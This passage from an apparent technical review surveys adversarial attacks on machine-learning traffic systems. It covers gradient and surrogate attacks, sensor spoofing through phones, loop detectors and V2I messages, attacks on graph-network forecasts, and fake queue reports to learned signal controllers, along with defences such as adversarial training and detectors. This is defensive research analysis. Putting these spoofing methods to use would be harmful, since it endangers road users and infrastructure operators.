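xₖ is the input after k steps, and α is the size of one step. The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest input that the budget allows, here by trimming any pixel change larger than ε down to ε.

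This search isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging change. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and ended with very similar losses every time. They conjecture that other attacks using the same gradients wouldn't do much better. Their results are reasonable evidence for this, but a failed attack still doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better search may succeed.

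Both formulas also use the correct answer y. An attacker can see whether a road has a crack, but can't know the traffic speed half an hour from now. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes the same difficulty in another prediction problem. The attacker can instead push the model's output up, down, or away from its forecast for the unaltered input. An experiment that gives the attacker the recorded future speeds may therefore overstate the danger.

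### Why a noise test proves little

Take a model that multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of 0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.5 in either direction. If all the changes go up, the output rises by

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5.0

Now suppose that random noise changes every input by the same 0.5, with a coin toss deciding each direction. Most of the changes cancel out, and the standard deviation of the output is

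√1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16

Suppose also that a rise of 1.0 would change a decision. Random noise would cause a rise that large only by exceeding six standard deviations, which happens less than once in a billion trials. A tester who tried a million noisy inputs would almost certainly see no failures and might call the model robust. An attacker could still cause a failure by raising every input by 0.1, a fifth of the budget.

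The ratio between the two effects is √1,000, or about 32, and it grows with the number of inputs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a similar result for linear classifiers in general. The random noise such a classifier tolerates is larger than the smallest successful attack by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs.

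Training on noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random changes to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of images altered with the fast gradient sign method. A network trained without the noise misclassified 89.4%.

Researchers dispute how far the linear example applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found more nonlinearity in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which counts against it. But a classifier doesn't have to be exactly linear to resist random noise better than an attack. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derived bounds for nonlinear classifiers and found that those with limited curvature also resisted random noise far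 better than worst-case changes. The linear example is therefore a sound reason to distrust noise tests, even if it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

Adding sensors can make a model both more accurate and easier to attack. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show that the worst squared error of a linear model is

(|e| + ε × sum of the absolute weights)²

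where e is the error without an attack and ε limits the change to each input. In the model above, the weights sum to 10, so with ε = 0.5 an ordinary error of 2 can become 7. They also construct a case with m inputs, each only weakly related to the answer, in which the average squared error is 1/m but the weights sum to √m. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 cuts the ordinary error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and makes the attacker's largest shift ten times as big.

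That calculation assumes the attacker can change every input. An attacker who can change only 10 of the 1,000 inputs in the first example can move the output by at most 0.05.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants and can do. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. For traffic systems it helps to split capabilities into access, budget and timing, as in this invented attack on a traffic forecast:

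| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which wrong output does the attacker want? | A forecast at least 15 mph too low on one road, so that operators divert traffic |
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know about the model? | Its general type, but not its weights |
| Access | Which inputs can the attacker change? | Position reports from 20 phones |
| Budget | How much can the attacker change? | Speeds and routes must look plausible |
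| Timing | When can the attacker act, and how often? | During the ten minutes before the forecast, after training has finished |

A success rate is hard to interpret without these details. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that success rates from different threat models are not directly comparable. An attack that works 90% of the time but requires control of every detector may be less worrying than one that works 20% of the time and requires only a phone.

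Budgets can also limit the attacker's effort. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists limits on queries, computing power and time, and these apply equally to traffic models. The order of moves also matters. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must choose a method first, because the defender can then train a model on examples of that method. An agency that installs a model and leaves it unchanged for years gives up that advantage.

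### Attacks without access to the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate its gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, though they may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Many cases lie in between, for example when an attacker knows the type of network but not its weights.

Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the model except a few replaceable secrets, such as keys. Details leak and vendors sell the same software to many customers, so this is a sensible assumption for testing a defence, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is.

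An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the model's score changes. Other methods need only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is easy if the attacker can buy the crack-detection software and run it at home. It is much harder on Interstate 24, where the signs display the output but change only every 30 seconds. A thousand queries there would take more than eight hours, and the attacker would have to falsify the radar readings for each one.

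The attacker can also train a surrogate model, a copy that imitates the target, and run a white-box attack on the copy. Changes that fool the surrogate often fool the target as well, a property called transfer. This happens in the 1,000-input model because the attacker needs the correct sign for most of the weights, but not their accurate values. If the surrogate has the correct sign for only 80% of the weights, an attacker who follows those signs moves 800 inputs the right way and 200 the wrong way, and the output still rises by 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0.

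Real networks are more complicated, but models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Vassilev and colleagues cite research suggesting that transfer also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

Transfer usually weakens an attack. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, changes calculated on a different network fooled the target 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for changes calculated on the target itself. A transferred attack can still succeed, though. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who used a surrogate to evade Proofpoint's commercial email filter.

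### Which changes are possible in the world

A realizable attack uses only changes that an attacker could make in the real world, through a channel they can reach. With road data, an attacker can rarely set every input freely, although the formulas above assume they can.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's label for a photograph by altering its pixels by about one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. An attacker who controls the link between a camera and its server can make such a change. An attacker in the street can only change an object in view, which covers many pixels and looks different as the distance, angle and light change. The attacker can allow for this by searching for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. Vassilev and colleagues cite printed spectacle frames and stickers on road signs as attacks that worked physically.

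**A loop detector** is a coil of wire under the road surface that senses the metal in vehicles above it. Roadside equipment turns its on-off signals into counts and occupancy. A gradient attack may produce a count of 12.4 vehicles, which no detector can report. Counts at neighbouring detectors also have to agree, since a car that passes one should soon reach the next. An attacker needs access to the roadside cabinet or the data link to send arbitrary values. Parking a car on the loop requires neither, but it affects only one lane and is easy to see.

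**A phone's position report.** A phone's owner controls its software and can report a false position and speed without touching any road equipment. They can add false vehicles but usually cannot remove other people's reports, so the effect depends on how many other phones are reporting nearby. If ten phones correctly report 60 mph and an attacker adds five false reports of 0 mph, the average falls to 40 mph. With 100 correct reports, it falls only to about 57 mph. The attack is therefore easiest on a quiet road, unless the service filters out reports that disagree with the rest.

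An attacker could paint a false crack on a road surface or cover a real one. They would have to work in a traffic lane, usually without knowing when the survey vehicle will come, and the paint would have to survive weather and tyres until then. The Texas survey images record both brightness and depth. Paint changes the brightness but leaves the depth almost unchanged, so it may not affect the output of a network that uses both. Someone who handles the image files after the survey could edit them directly and would face none of these obstacles.

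Most of these limits concern how inputs relate to each other, so capping each change separately does not enforce them. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of computer-security data in which standard image attacks produced inputs that could not exist. Such attacks are likely to produce impossible detector counts too, so an attack that changes each count independently is weak evidence of a risk on the road.

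Criminals often don't need optimization to make adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### How NIST classifies attacks

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to cause wrong outputs, disrupt the service, or extract private information about the model or its training data. In it, Vassilev and colleagues call the use of adversarial examples "evasion" because the classic case is malicious content that gets past a filter.

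Most models in traffic and road management are predictive. A language model that chooses signal phases, such as Traffic-R1, belongs in the taxonomy's generative AI half, which also covers attacks through instructions hidden in text.

The taxonomy leaves out failures that need no attacker, as well as conventional attacks on the computers that run the model. An agency that used it as a complete list of risks would miss both a wet camera lens and a stolen password. Placing its categories next to the ones it omits gives:

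| Kind of problem | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An input that the attacker chooses to make a model err | While the model is in use |
| False data injection | Fabricated measurements, whether or not the system uses machine learning | While the system is in use |
| Data poisoning | The examples from which a model learns | Before or during training, or at an update |
| Ordinary noise | An input, with nobody choosing the change | At any time |
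| Computer intrusion | Anything the intruder can reach, including inputs, weights and results | At any time |

The categories overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. Intrusion is a way of getting access, and false data injection is a way of delivering an input. An attacker could break into a roadside cabinet and send false counts calculated to mislead a particular network, which would combine intrusion, false data injection and an adversarial example.

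### Three hard cases

Suppose an attacker fabricates reports of 20 cars waiting on an empty side road, and the signal gives that road a green light. Experiments on learned signals have used fake queues like this. An ordinary controller, or a police officer with only those reports, would do the same. Gilmer and colleagues would still call the reports an adversarial example, because they count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and they note that hand-written rules can be fooled too. But the attack's success is not evidence of a weakness in the network. To find one, researchers would have to test both a crude fake queue and false reports of the same size calculated to fool the network, on the learned controller and on a conventional one, and attribute only the extra harm to the learned controller to the learning.

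A dirty road sign is ordinary noise if the dirt came from passing lorries. If somebody threw mud at the sign to hide it, it is a crude attack, and if they calculated where to put the mud, it is also an adversarial example in the narrow sense. A photograph may not show which happened. The crew cleans the sign in every case, but the difference matters for estimating risk. Past records can show how often signs get dirty, but an attacker can pick the sign where a mistake would do the most damage.

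The third case is a hacker who waits until the crack detector has run and then changes a road's PCI in the database from 48 to 58. The agency may choose the wrong treatment, but the model's input and output were both correct, so this is intrusion and not an adversarial example. Access controls and a log of changes might have helped, but a more robust model would not have. The same hacker could instead have used an adversarial example by altering the images before the model ran. That would be harder, so they would need a reason to do it, such as auditors comparing the database with the model's original output.

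### Attacks over several decisions

Most research on adversarial examples deals with one input and one output, whereas a traffic system makes a series of decisions that depend on earlier ones. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, a work-in-progress paper from November, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) replace the single altered input with an attack policy, a plan for what the attacker should attempt in every state of the system.

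At each step, the attacker tries to force a particular action and succeeds with probability α. If the attempt fails, the system behaves as it normally would. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ is therefore

α × (1 if the forced action leads to s′, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (the normal chance of moving to s′)

The attacker gets a reward for reaching a target state, and more for reaching it sooner. A standard planning method then finds the best policy. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified driverless car that the attacker wants to stop. The attacker's best move while the car is keeping its lane can depend on sensors the car uses only later, when slowing down or parking. Suppose the attacker must succeed at two tricks in a row, with one try at each. A route with success chances of 0.9 and 0.2 works 18% of the time, while one with chances of 0.5 and 0.6 works 30% of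 the time, so the route with the harder first trick is better.

Choi and colleagues' method adds something to the timing part of a threat model, but it isn't evidence that such attacks work. They haven't tested it on a real system. They assume that the attacker knows all the system's states and the chance of success in each, and that a failed attempt has no effect.

The idea applies to connected road equipment. Under the 10 mph rule on Interstate 24, a false 30 mph limit at one gantry could hold the next three gantries upstream to 40, 50 and 60 mph, even if their own radar readings were correct, unless another rule corrected the false limit.

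## Attacks on traffic forecasts

An attacker who sends false sensor readings to a forecasting model can make it predict a jam on a clear road or miss one that is about to form. Since 2021, researchers have done this to many of the standard deep networks for traffic forecasting, using recorded data rather than live systems. They have measured the resulting forecast errors in detail, but have done much less to find out whether drivers would lose time.

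### How a graph network forecasts traffic

Most of this research uses graph neural networks. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. Here each node is a sensor or a stretch of road, and the links usually join nodes that are close together on the road network. A typical model takes the last hour of readings from every sensor, one every five minutes, and predicts the readings for the next hour.

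Part of the network follows each sensor's readings through time, and another part mixes the readings of linked sensors. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, write the mixing step as

H′ = g(Â H W)

H has one row of values for each sensor. W and g are the weights and cut-off of an ordinary layer. The new part is Â, a table of link strengths. Multiplying H by Â replaces each sensor's values with roughly a weighted average of its own values and its neighbours' values.

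Suppose that sensors stand in a line along a road and all read 60 km/h. The mixing step gives equal weight to a sensor and the one on either side of it. An attacker changes the reading at sensor C to 50 km/h. Its neighbour B now averages 50, 60 and 60, which is 56.7, so a false change of 10 km/h at C has passed on about 3.3 km/h to B. A second step carries it further:

| Change in km/h | A | B | C | D | E |
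|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reading | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 0 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 | 0 |
| After two steps | −1.1 | −2.2 | −3.3 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Averaging by itself spreads the change out, but a real network also multiplies by learned weights. A weight of 3 in the first step would change B's value by the full 10 km/h.

Zhu and colleagues proved that in a graph neural network with L layers, a false reading can affect forecasts at most L links away, and they note that most such models have three layers or fewer. However, the proof covers a single forecast, and many models predict five minutes ahead, then use that prediction as an input for the next five. A 15-minute forecast takes three rounds, so in a two-layer model a false reading could affect forecasts up to six links away. The popular model Graph WaveNet also learns its own links from the data, which need not follow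 the road.

Experiments show that altering one detector's readings can affect forecasts well beyond its immediate neighbours. In *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) changed the speed readings of one of 100 detectors in Los Angeles by up to 15 km/h. Forecast error rose by at least 5% at 69 to 82 of the detectors, depending on the model.

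### Why a forecast is different from a photograph

An attack on a traffic forecast can't start from the correct answer, as an attack on a photograph can, because the traffic hasn't happened yet. Zhu and colleagues instead push the forecast as far as they can from the one the model would otherwise have made. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun steer the forecast towards the highest speed in the data if traffic is currently slower than average, and towards the lowest otherwise. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) uses the model's own forecast, plus a little random noise, in place of the correct answer.

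The attacker also has to choose which sensors to alter, since few attackers could reach every detector in a city. Someone attacking an image classifier usually aims for one wrong label, but someone attacking a forecast may try to spoil predictions across a whole city or change the forecast for a single road. The early papers targeted the whole city, which was later found to hide a lot.

### The first attacks

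Zhu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could send inputs to the model and see the forecasts, but knew nothing about its internal workings. Their method changes all the chosen readings by small random amounts, then by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and compares the two forecasts to get a rough estimate of the gradient from two queries. A greedy search picks the sensors with the largest effect for their cost.

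Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun assumed full access to the model and looked for the one sensor whose alteration would do the most harm. Liu, Liu and Jiang altered 10% of the sensors and let the selection of sensors vary over time.

| Study | Sensors altered | Allowed change | Models and data | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | As many as a budget of 50 links allows | Down to zero, or up by 50% | T-GCN, ST-GCN and A3T-GCN; Los Angeles and Hong Kong | Forecasts moved by 4 to 13 km/h on average in Los Angeles, and 12 to 33 km/h in Hong Kong |
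| Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun | 1 of 200 | 15 km/h | STGCN, DCRNN and Graph WaveNet; California | Percentage error rose by 15 to 17% of its normal value |
| Liu, Liu and Jiang | 10% of 325, and of 207 | Half the range of speeds in the data | Graph WaveNet; San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles | Average error rose from 2.0 to 6.1 mph in the Bay Area, and from 6.4 to 7.9 mph in Los Angeles |

The rows are not comparable, and some of the results look worse than they are. Zhu and colleagues limit each attack by the combined number of links its target sensors have. Sensors average 14 links in the Los Angeles data and 2 in the Hong Kong data, so the same limit allows an attack on three or four average sensors in Los Angeles and 25 in Hong Kong. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Hong Kong's forecasts are more vulnerable because its traffic changes sharply during the day, but the larger number of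 sensors attacked seems at least as likely an explanation.

The attack also runs for 30,000 rounds of two queries each. Against a live forecast that updates every five minutes, 60,000 queries would take about 208 days, and the traffic the attacker wanted to misrepresent would have passed long before then. In practice, the attacker would need a copy of the model.

Liu, Liu and Jiang's headline figure, a "67.8% performance degradation" in the Bay Area, understates their result because they divide the increase in error by the error after the attack. Relative to the normal error, the increase is about 210%. But they also describe the altered readings as imperceptible to people, and people would notice a change of half the data's range, which the attack allows. If speeds in the data run from 0 to 70 mph, a sensor could be wrong by 35 mph.

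The single-sensor attack changes speed readings by the most believable amount, since speeds at these detectors often vary by 15 km/h anyway. Its overall effect is modest, and a model that was normally wrong by 5% would be wrong by about 5.8%. But the error rose by more than 30% at 17 to 22 of the 200 sensors. Random noise of the same size at the same sensor raised the error by only about 2% overall, and by no more than 30% at any sensor. This fits the earlier argument that testing a model with noise gives little information about how it handles attacks.

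On a busy road, an attacker would probably have to produce the false reading by falsifying the data on its way from the sensor. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun suggest that the attacker could do it by driving past the sensor, but if 100 vehicles pass in five minutes, one car going 15 km/h slower than the rest lowers the average speed by only 0.15 km/h.

### Training the forecaster to resist

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Liu, Liu and Jiang tested this on Bay Area traffic forecasts and cut the forecast error under attack from about 6.2 mph to about 2.5 mph.

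Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) adapted adversarial training to traffic forecasting in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*. A second network learns which sensors to attack at each stage of training. The forecaster also learns from an earlier version of itself so that it doesn't forget how to handle sensors attacked earlier. Contrary to their expectation, they found that attacking fewer sensors during training worked better. Training became unstable with 80% of sensors under attack, so they used 10%.

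In tests with 20% of sensors altered, the average error on Bay Area speeds was:

| Training | No attack (mph) | Under attack (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78 | 6.42 to 7.82 |
| Standard adversarial training | 1.89 | 2.18 to 2.23 |
| Version by Liu, Zhang and Liu | 1.80 | 2.02 to 2.09 |

Most of the improvement comes from the standard method, which slightly reduces accuracy when there is no attack. The main benefit of the new version is that it avoids this loss, though not on every dataset. On a second Californian dataset, which records traffic flow, the new version raised the error without an attack by about 9%.

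Measures that require fewer resources are less dependable. Zhu and colleagues recommend dropout, which switches off random parts of the input during training, because they think it adds robustness and keeps accuracy high, but their results are mixed. For one model in Los Angeles, dropout reduced the effect of the attack from 12.7 to 3.1 km/h, but it also lowered the model's accuracy without an attack from 89% to 73%. For the same model in Hong Kong, dropout made the attack stronger, and switching off random links instead nearly tripled the attack's effect.

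*Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) instead changes the design of the forecaster to combine traffic patterns at several scales. It reports better resistance to adversarial inputs only "to some extent" and a much clearer gain when data are missing.

### False readings that look like congestion

By 2023, published studies suggested that adversarial training had largely solved the problem of attacks on traffic forecasts. Zhang (2026) argues in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* that these studies tested the wrong attack and measured the wrong thing.

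The measurement problem is simple arithmetic. In one test, Zhang attacked a connected group of five sensors out of 325 in the Bay Area, and the average error at those five rose from 1.9 to 6.1 mph. If no other forecast changed, the average over the whole network would rise by

5 × 4.2 / 325 ≈ 0.06 mph

An operator who watched only the network average would miss it, and so would a researcher.

The second change is to the attack. Earlier work limited how far each reading could move, a rule taken from image research. Zhang points out that somebody who controls a sensor can report any speed the hardware could plausibly measure, and that the difficulty is making the false readings look normal. The new attack therefore has no fixed limit on size. It searches for readings that push the forecast towards a jam, with penalties for differing from neighbouring sensors, for changing speed too abruptly,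 and for altering too many readings. The result resembles a real slowdown spreading along a road, which requires the attacker to also alter the sensors one link away from the five targets.

Zhang tested five forecasters on three datasets, with full knowledge of each model. These are some of the average errors on the attacked road, in mph:

| Model and area | No defence | Older adversarial training | Trained on this attack | With Zhang's detector |
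|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, Bay Area | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| DCRNN, Bay Area | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| STTN, Bay Area | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Graph WaveNet, Los Angeles | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| STGCN, Los Angeles | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

The older adversarial training method comes from Liu, Zhang and Liu. Zhang calls it nearly useless here, which is right for most of the 15 combinations of model and data. It made results worse in five of them. But it halved the error of STTN, an attention-based model, on the Bay Area data, and on the flow data it protected STTN better than Zhang's own defence did.

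The detector checks whether each reading fits those upstream and downstream of it and whether it changes naturally over time. The forecaster receives the result as an extra input, so it can rely less on suspect sensors. The defence with the detector beat training on the attack alone in 13 of the 15 combinations, with almost no loss of accuracy in normal use. An attacker who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it raised the Graph WaveNet error in the Bay Area only from 11.9 to 13.6 mph, but even 11.9 mph is about six times the normal error. In Los Angeles, where the data are noisier, the defence with the detector roughly halved the error of two models, but all five still had average errors of 20 mph or more.

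The detector raised no false alarms on the slowest quarter of ordinary readings. Zhang concedes that a real event could still look like an attack, and a sudden crash would be a harder test than a normal rush hour.

Some of the largest errors are less alarming than they look. One undefended model was wrong by an average of 105 mph in Los Angeles, which is possible only if it predicted absurd speeds, probably negative ones, that a simple check on the output would catch.

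Researchers disagree about how much secrecy helps. Zhu and colleagues advise operators not to publish the graph, because knowing it makes the attack more efficient. But Zhang found that in three of four tests, picking the sensors with the most links did more damage than a method using a trained model. Anyone could estimate which sensors those are from a road map. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun had earlier found that the best-connected sensor was a poor target, perhaps because its many neighbours diluted the false reading. Both results may hold, since Liu and colleagues altered one sensor to harm the whole network and Zhang altered five. An agency can't yet use either result to draw up a reliable list of sensors to protect.

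Forecasting models that don't use a graph are similarly vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) examines networks that carry a compact summary of the past from one time step to the next. Attacks designed to evade a detector raised the average error on San Francisco traffic data from 0.012 to 0.069. Retraining on such attacks reduced the error only to 0.065.

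### From a bad forecast to a delay

Zhang traces the effect of one attack through to the forecast, but not to a decision based on it. Traffic on a Bay Area freeway was moving at 68.1 mph, but the false readings showed 58.6 mph. From these readings, the undefended network forecast 31 mph. Repeating the last reading would have given 58.6 mph, so most of the error came from the network. The model trained on this attack predicted 53.9 mph, and the one with the detector predicted 60.3 mph.

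For a five-mile trip, these speeds give:

| Forecast | Predicted time (minutes) | False delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| True speed, 68.1 mph | 4.4 | – |
| With detector, 60.3 mph | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Trained on the attack, 53.9 mph | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Undefended, 31 mph | 9.7 | 5.3 |

Zhang reports a 26% longer travel time for the model trained on the attack and calls it "enough to trigger rerouting". The increase is little more than a minute, and few drivers would leave a freeway for that. Five minutes might persuade them, but Zhang didn't simulate drivers to test this.

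None of the other forecast attacks described above goes further than forecast error either. Whether a false forecast causes delay depends on how many people act on it and how much room the other road has. Traffic engineers often estimate this with a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads:

travel time = f × (1 + b × (n / c)^p)

Here f is the travel time on an empty road, n is the number of vehicles and c is the road's capacity. b and p are usually 0.15 and 4.

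Take a main road with a capacity of 4,000 vehicles an hour that takes 10 minutes when empty, and a side road with a capacity of 1,000 that takes 12. In one hour, 3,000 drivers use the main road and 500 the side road. A false forecast of a jam then sends some of them to the side road:

| Drivers diverted | Main road (minutes) | Side road (minutes) | Change in total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 12.1 | – |
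| 200 | 10.4 | 12.4 | +0.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 21.1 | +38% |

With the same forecast error, the decision error is about 60 times as large when 1,000 drivers follow the advice. The 500 people who always use the side road lose nine minutes each, even if they never looked at the forecast.

The studies that do measure travel time leave out the forecasting network. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Eghtesad, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the same road formula, but its attacker directly changes the travel times that a navigation app shows. Drivers choose the route that appears fastest based on those false times. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to learn which roads to misreport, within a fixed budget, to maximize the total travel time of all trips.

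A follow-up, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026), adds a detector that also learns, by playing repeatedly against the attacker. The study simulated Sioux Falls, a small standard network with 24 junctions and 76 links, and two artificial networks. In Sioux Falls, the learned attack was 22% more effective than the best simpler one, and the learned detector did 14% better than the best alternative defence. In the results section, the detector is described as limiting the deviation in travel time "by" 24 to 38%, but the conclusion has "to 34%", which would be the amount left rather than the reduction, so it is hard to tell how much delay remained.

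The simulation's assumptions help both the attacker and the defender. The attacker sees every vehicle and can misreport the travel time on any road by any amount. But one correct alarm permanently ends the attack, whereas a real operator would first have to work out which data to discard. The simulation therefore gives a reason to worry about false travel times, but it does not estimate the effect of an altered road sensor.

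*Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing* (2026) measures regret, the extra minutes that ordinary forecast errors add to a trip compared with a route that keeps updating from live traffic. Forecasts based on regular daily and weekly patterns had nearly the same worst delays as routing on data ten minutes old. All the methods did worse between 3pm and 7pm. An operator who distrusts the live feed could thus switch to historical patterns with little added delay on a normal day, but those patterns would not show a crash.

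With few changes to existing methods, researchers could study how attacks on traffic forecasts affect planning. *Predict-then-Optimize Framework for Public Transport Line Redesign under Fluctuating Traffic Conditions* (2026) samples at random from the actual one-hour-ahead errors of DCRNN, one of the networks in Zhang's tests, and feeds the resulting travel times into a planner for bus lines. Replacing these accidental errors with errors from an attack would show whether the attack changes the plan.

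Drivers can ignore route advice, so a wrong travel time on a roadside display does no harm if nobody changes route, but they have to obey a ramp meter, the traffic light that controls entry to a freeway. Suppose 800 vehicles an hour arrive at a ramp whose meter normally lets in up to 900. If a false forecast of congestion cuts that to 600, the queue grows by 50 vehicles in 15 minutes and may block the street behind it. A false forecast of free-flowing traffic would let too many vehicles onto a freeway that is already filling up. Many meters use current detector readings instead of a forecast, so an attacker would have to falsify those readings enough to change the meter's rate, and it wouldn't matter whether the false readings also fooled a neural network.

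## False reports to learned traffic signals

Traffic signals, like many ramp meters, act on current readings more than on forecasts. A learned controller uses those readings directly to choose which approach gets a green light, so a false report can change the signal within seconds. Researchers have shown this repeatedly in simulation. In the most detailed recent experiment, an attacker who knew nothing about the controller's neural network did as much harm as one who knew all its weights.

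### How a network learns to choose the green

In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) trained a controller for a simulated junction in Cologne. The junction has four approaches, each with two incoming lanes that the signal controls. For each of these eight lanes, the controller receives the number of vehicles queuing and the time the first one has waited. These 16 numbers make up the state, which is the controller's only information about the traffic.

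Every ten seconds the controller chooses one of eight phases, none of which gives green to conflicting movements. If the phase changes, the first three of the ten seconds are yellow. The simulator then returns a reward:

reward = (W before − W now) / 200 + (Q before − Q now) / 40

W is the total waiting time, in seconds, of the first vehicles in the queues, and Q is the total number of queued vehicles. If W falls from 120 to 80 and Q falls from 14 to 10, the reward is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the queues grow, the reward is negative.

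The learned policy is a small network that takes the 16 numbers and outputs a probability for each phase. Training aims for a high sum of future rewards, with each step counting 1% less than the one before, so a reward ten minutes away counts about 55% as much as an immediate one. The training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO). After each batch of decisions, PPO estimates how much better each one turned out than expected, a quantity called the advantage, A. It then changes the weights to increase the average of

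min(w × A, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Here w is the new probability of the decision divided by the old one, and the clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Good decisions become more likely, but raising a probability by more than 20% in one round doesn't increase the formula's value any further. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the policy too much.

Saleh and colleagues trained the controller for 100,000 steps and froze its weights before the attacks. In normal traffic, the average accumulated wait was 5.3 seconds with the controller and 38.9 seconds with a fixed-time plan.

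### How a queue report reaches the controller

Queue lengths can come from loop detectors or cameras, but the Cologne study assumes that they come from vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) messages, which are radio reports from vehicles to roadside equipment. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) describes how I-SIG, a signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, uses such messages. Each equipped vehicle broadcasts its position and speed. A roadside radio receives the messages, and software uses a map of the junction to match each vehicle to a signal phase. A planning program then sets the green lights. The Cologne controller also needs a count of the vehicles queued in each lane.

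Each message carries a digital signature, which proves that it came from a device with a valid certificate. The device's owner can still falsify the reported position and speed before the device signs the message.

In the Cologne experiment, the attacker controls the reports from the north approach and can only add vehicles to its two queues. This makes the attack possible in principle. Saleh and colleagues suggest that the attacker could compromise a device that reports the count for the whole approach, or broadcast messages from several invented vehicles, which may take several certificates. They concede that one certified car might not be able to pose as many, although they later describe the attacker as "a single compromised vehicle". The simulation doesn't show how hard the attack would be, because that depends on how the system counts vehicles.

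### The Cologne attack

The attacker first watches the junction in normal use and records the state of the north approach and the phase the controller chooses. These records are enough to train a surrogate model that receives only four of the 16 numbers and predicts the phase correctly 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a surrogate that receives all 16. Before each decision, the attacker uses projected gradient steps to find the false queue lengths most likely to change the surrogate's normal choice, and sends them to the real controller.

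The attack budget applies to each lane separately, so a limit of 10 allows 20 invented vehicles on the approach. Over eight simulation runs, the average waits were:

| Method | What the attacker must know | Limit of 10 per lane (seconds) | Limit of 20 per lane (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random inflation | Nothing | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate | North approach and chosen phases | 15.4 | 27.2 |
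| Surrogate with full view | All reports and chosen phases | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always report the largest allowed queue | Nothing | 17.5 | 28.4 |

The crudest structured method did at least as much damage as the surrogate. An attacker who can only add vehicles already knows which direction to change the input, and the gradient search mostly ends up at the limit anyway. However, the surrogate attacked only 77% of decisions, which might make it harder to notice, and the attacker can give it a different goal, such as more green time for the north approach.

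Random inflation may have a weaker effect in large part because it adds fewer vehicles on average, a simpler explanation than the lack of structure that Saleh and colleagues cite. If the random numbers are spread evenly between zero and the limit, a limit of 20 adds an average of 10 vehicles per lane. The result with that limit, 16.2 seconds, is close to the 17.5 seconds from always adding 10.

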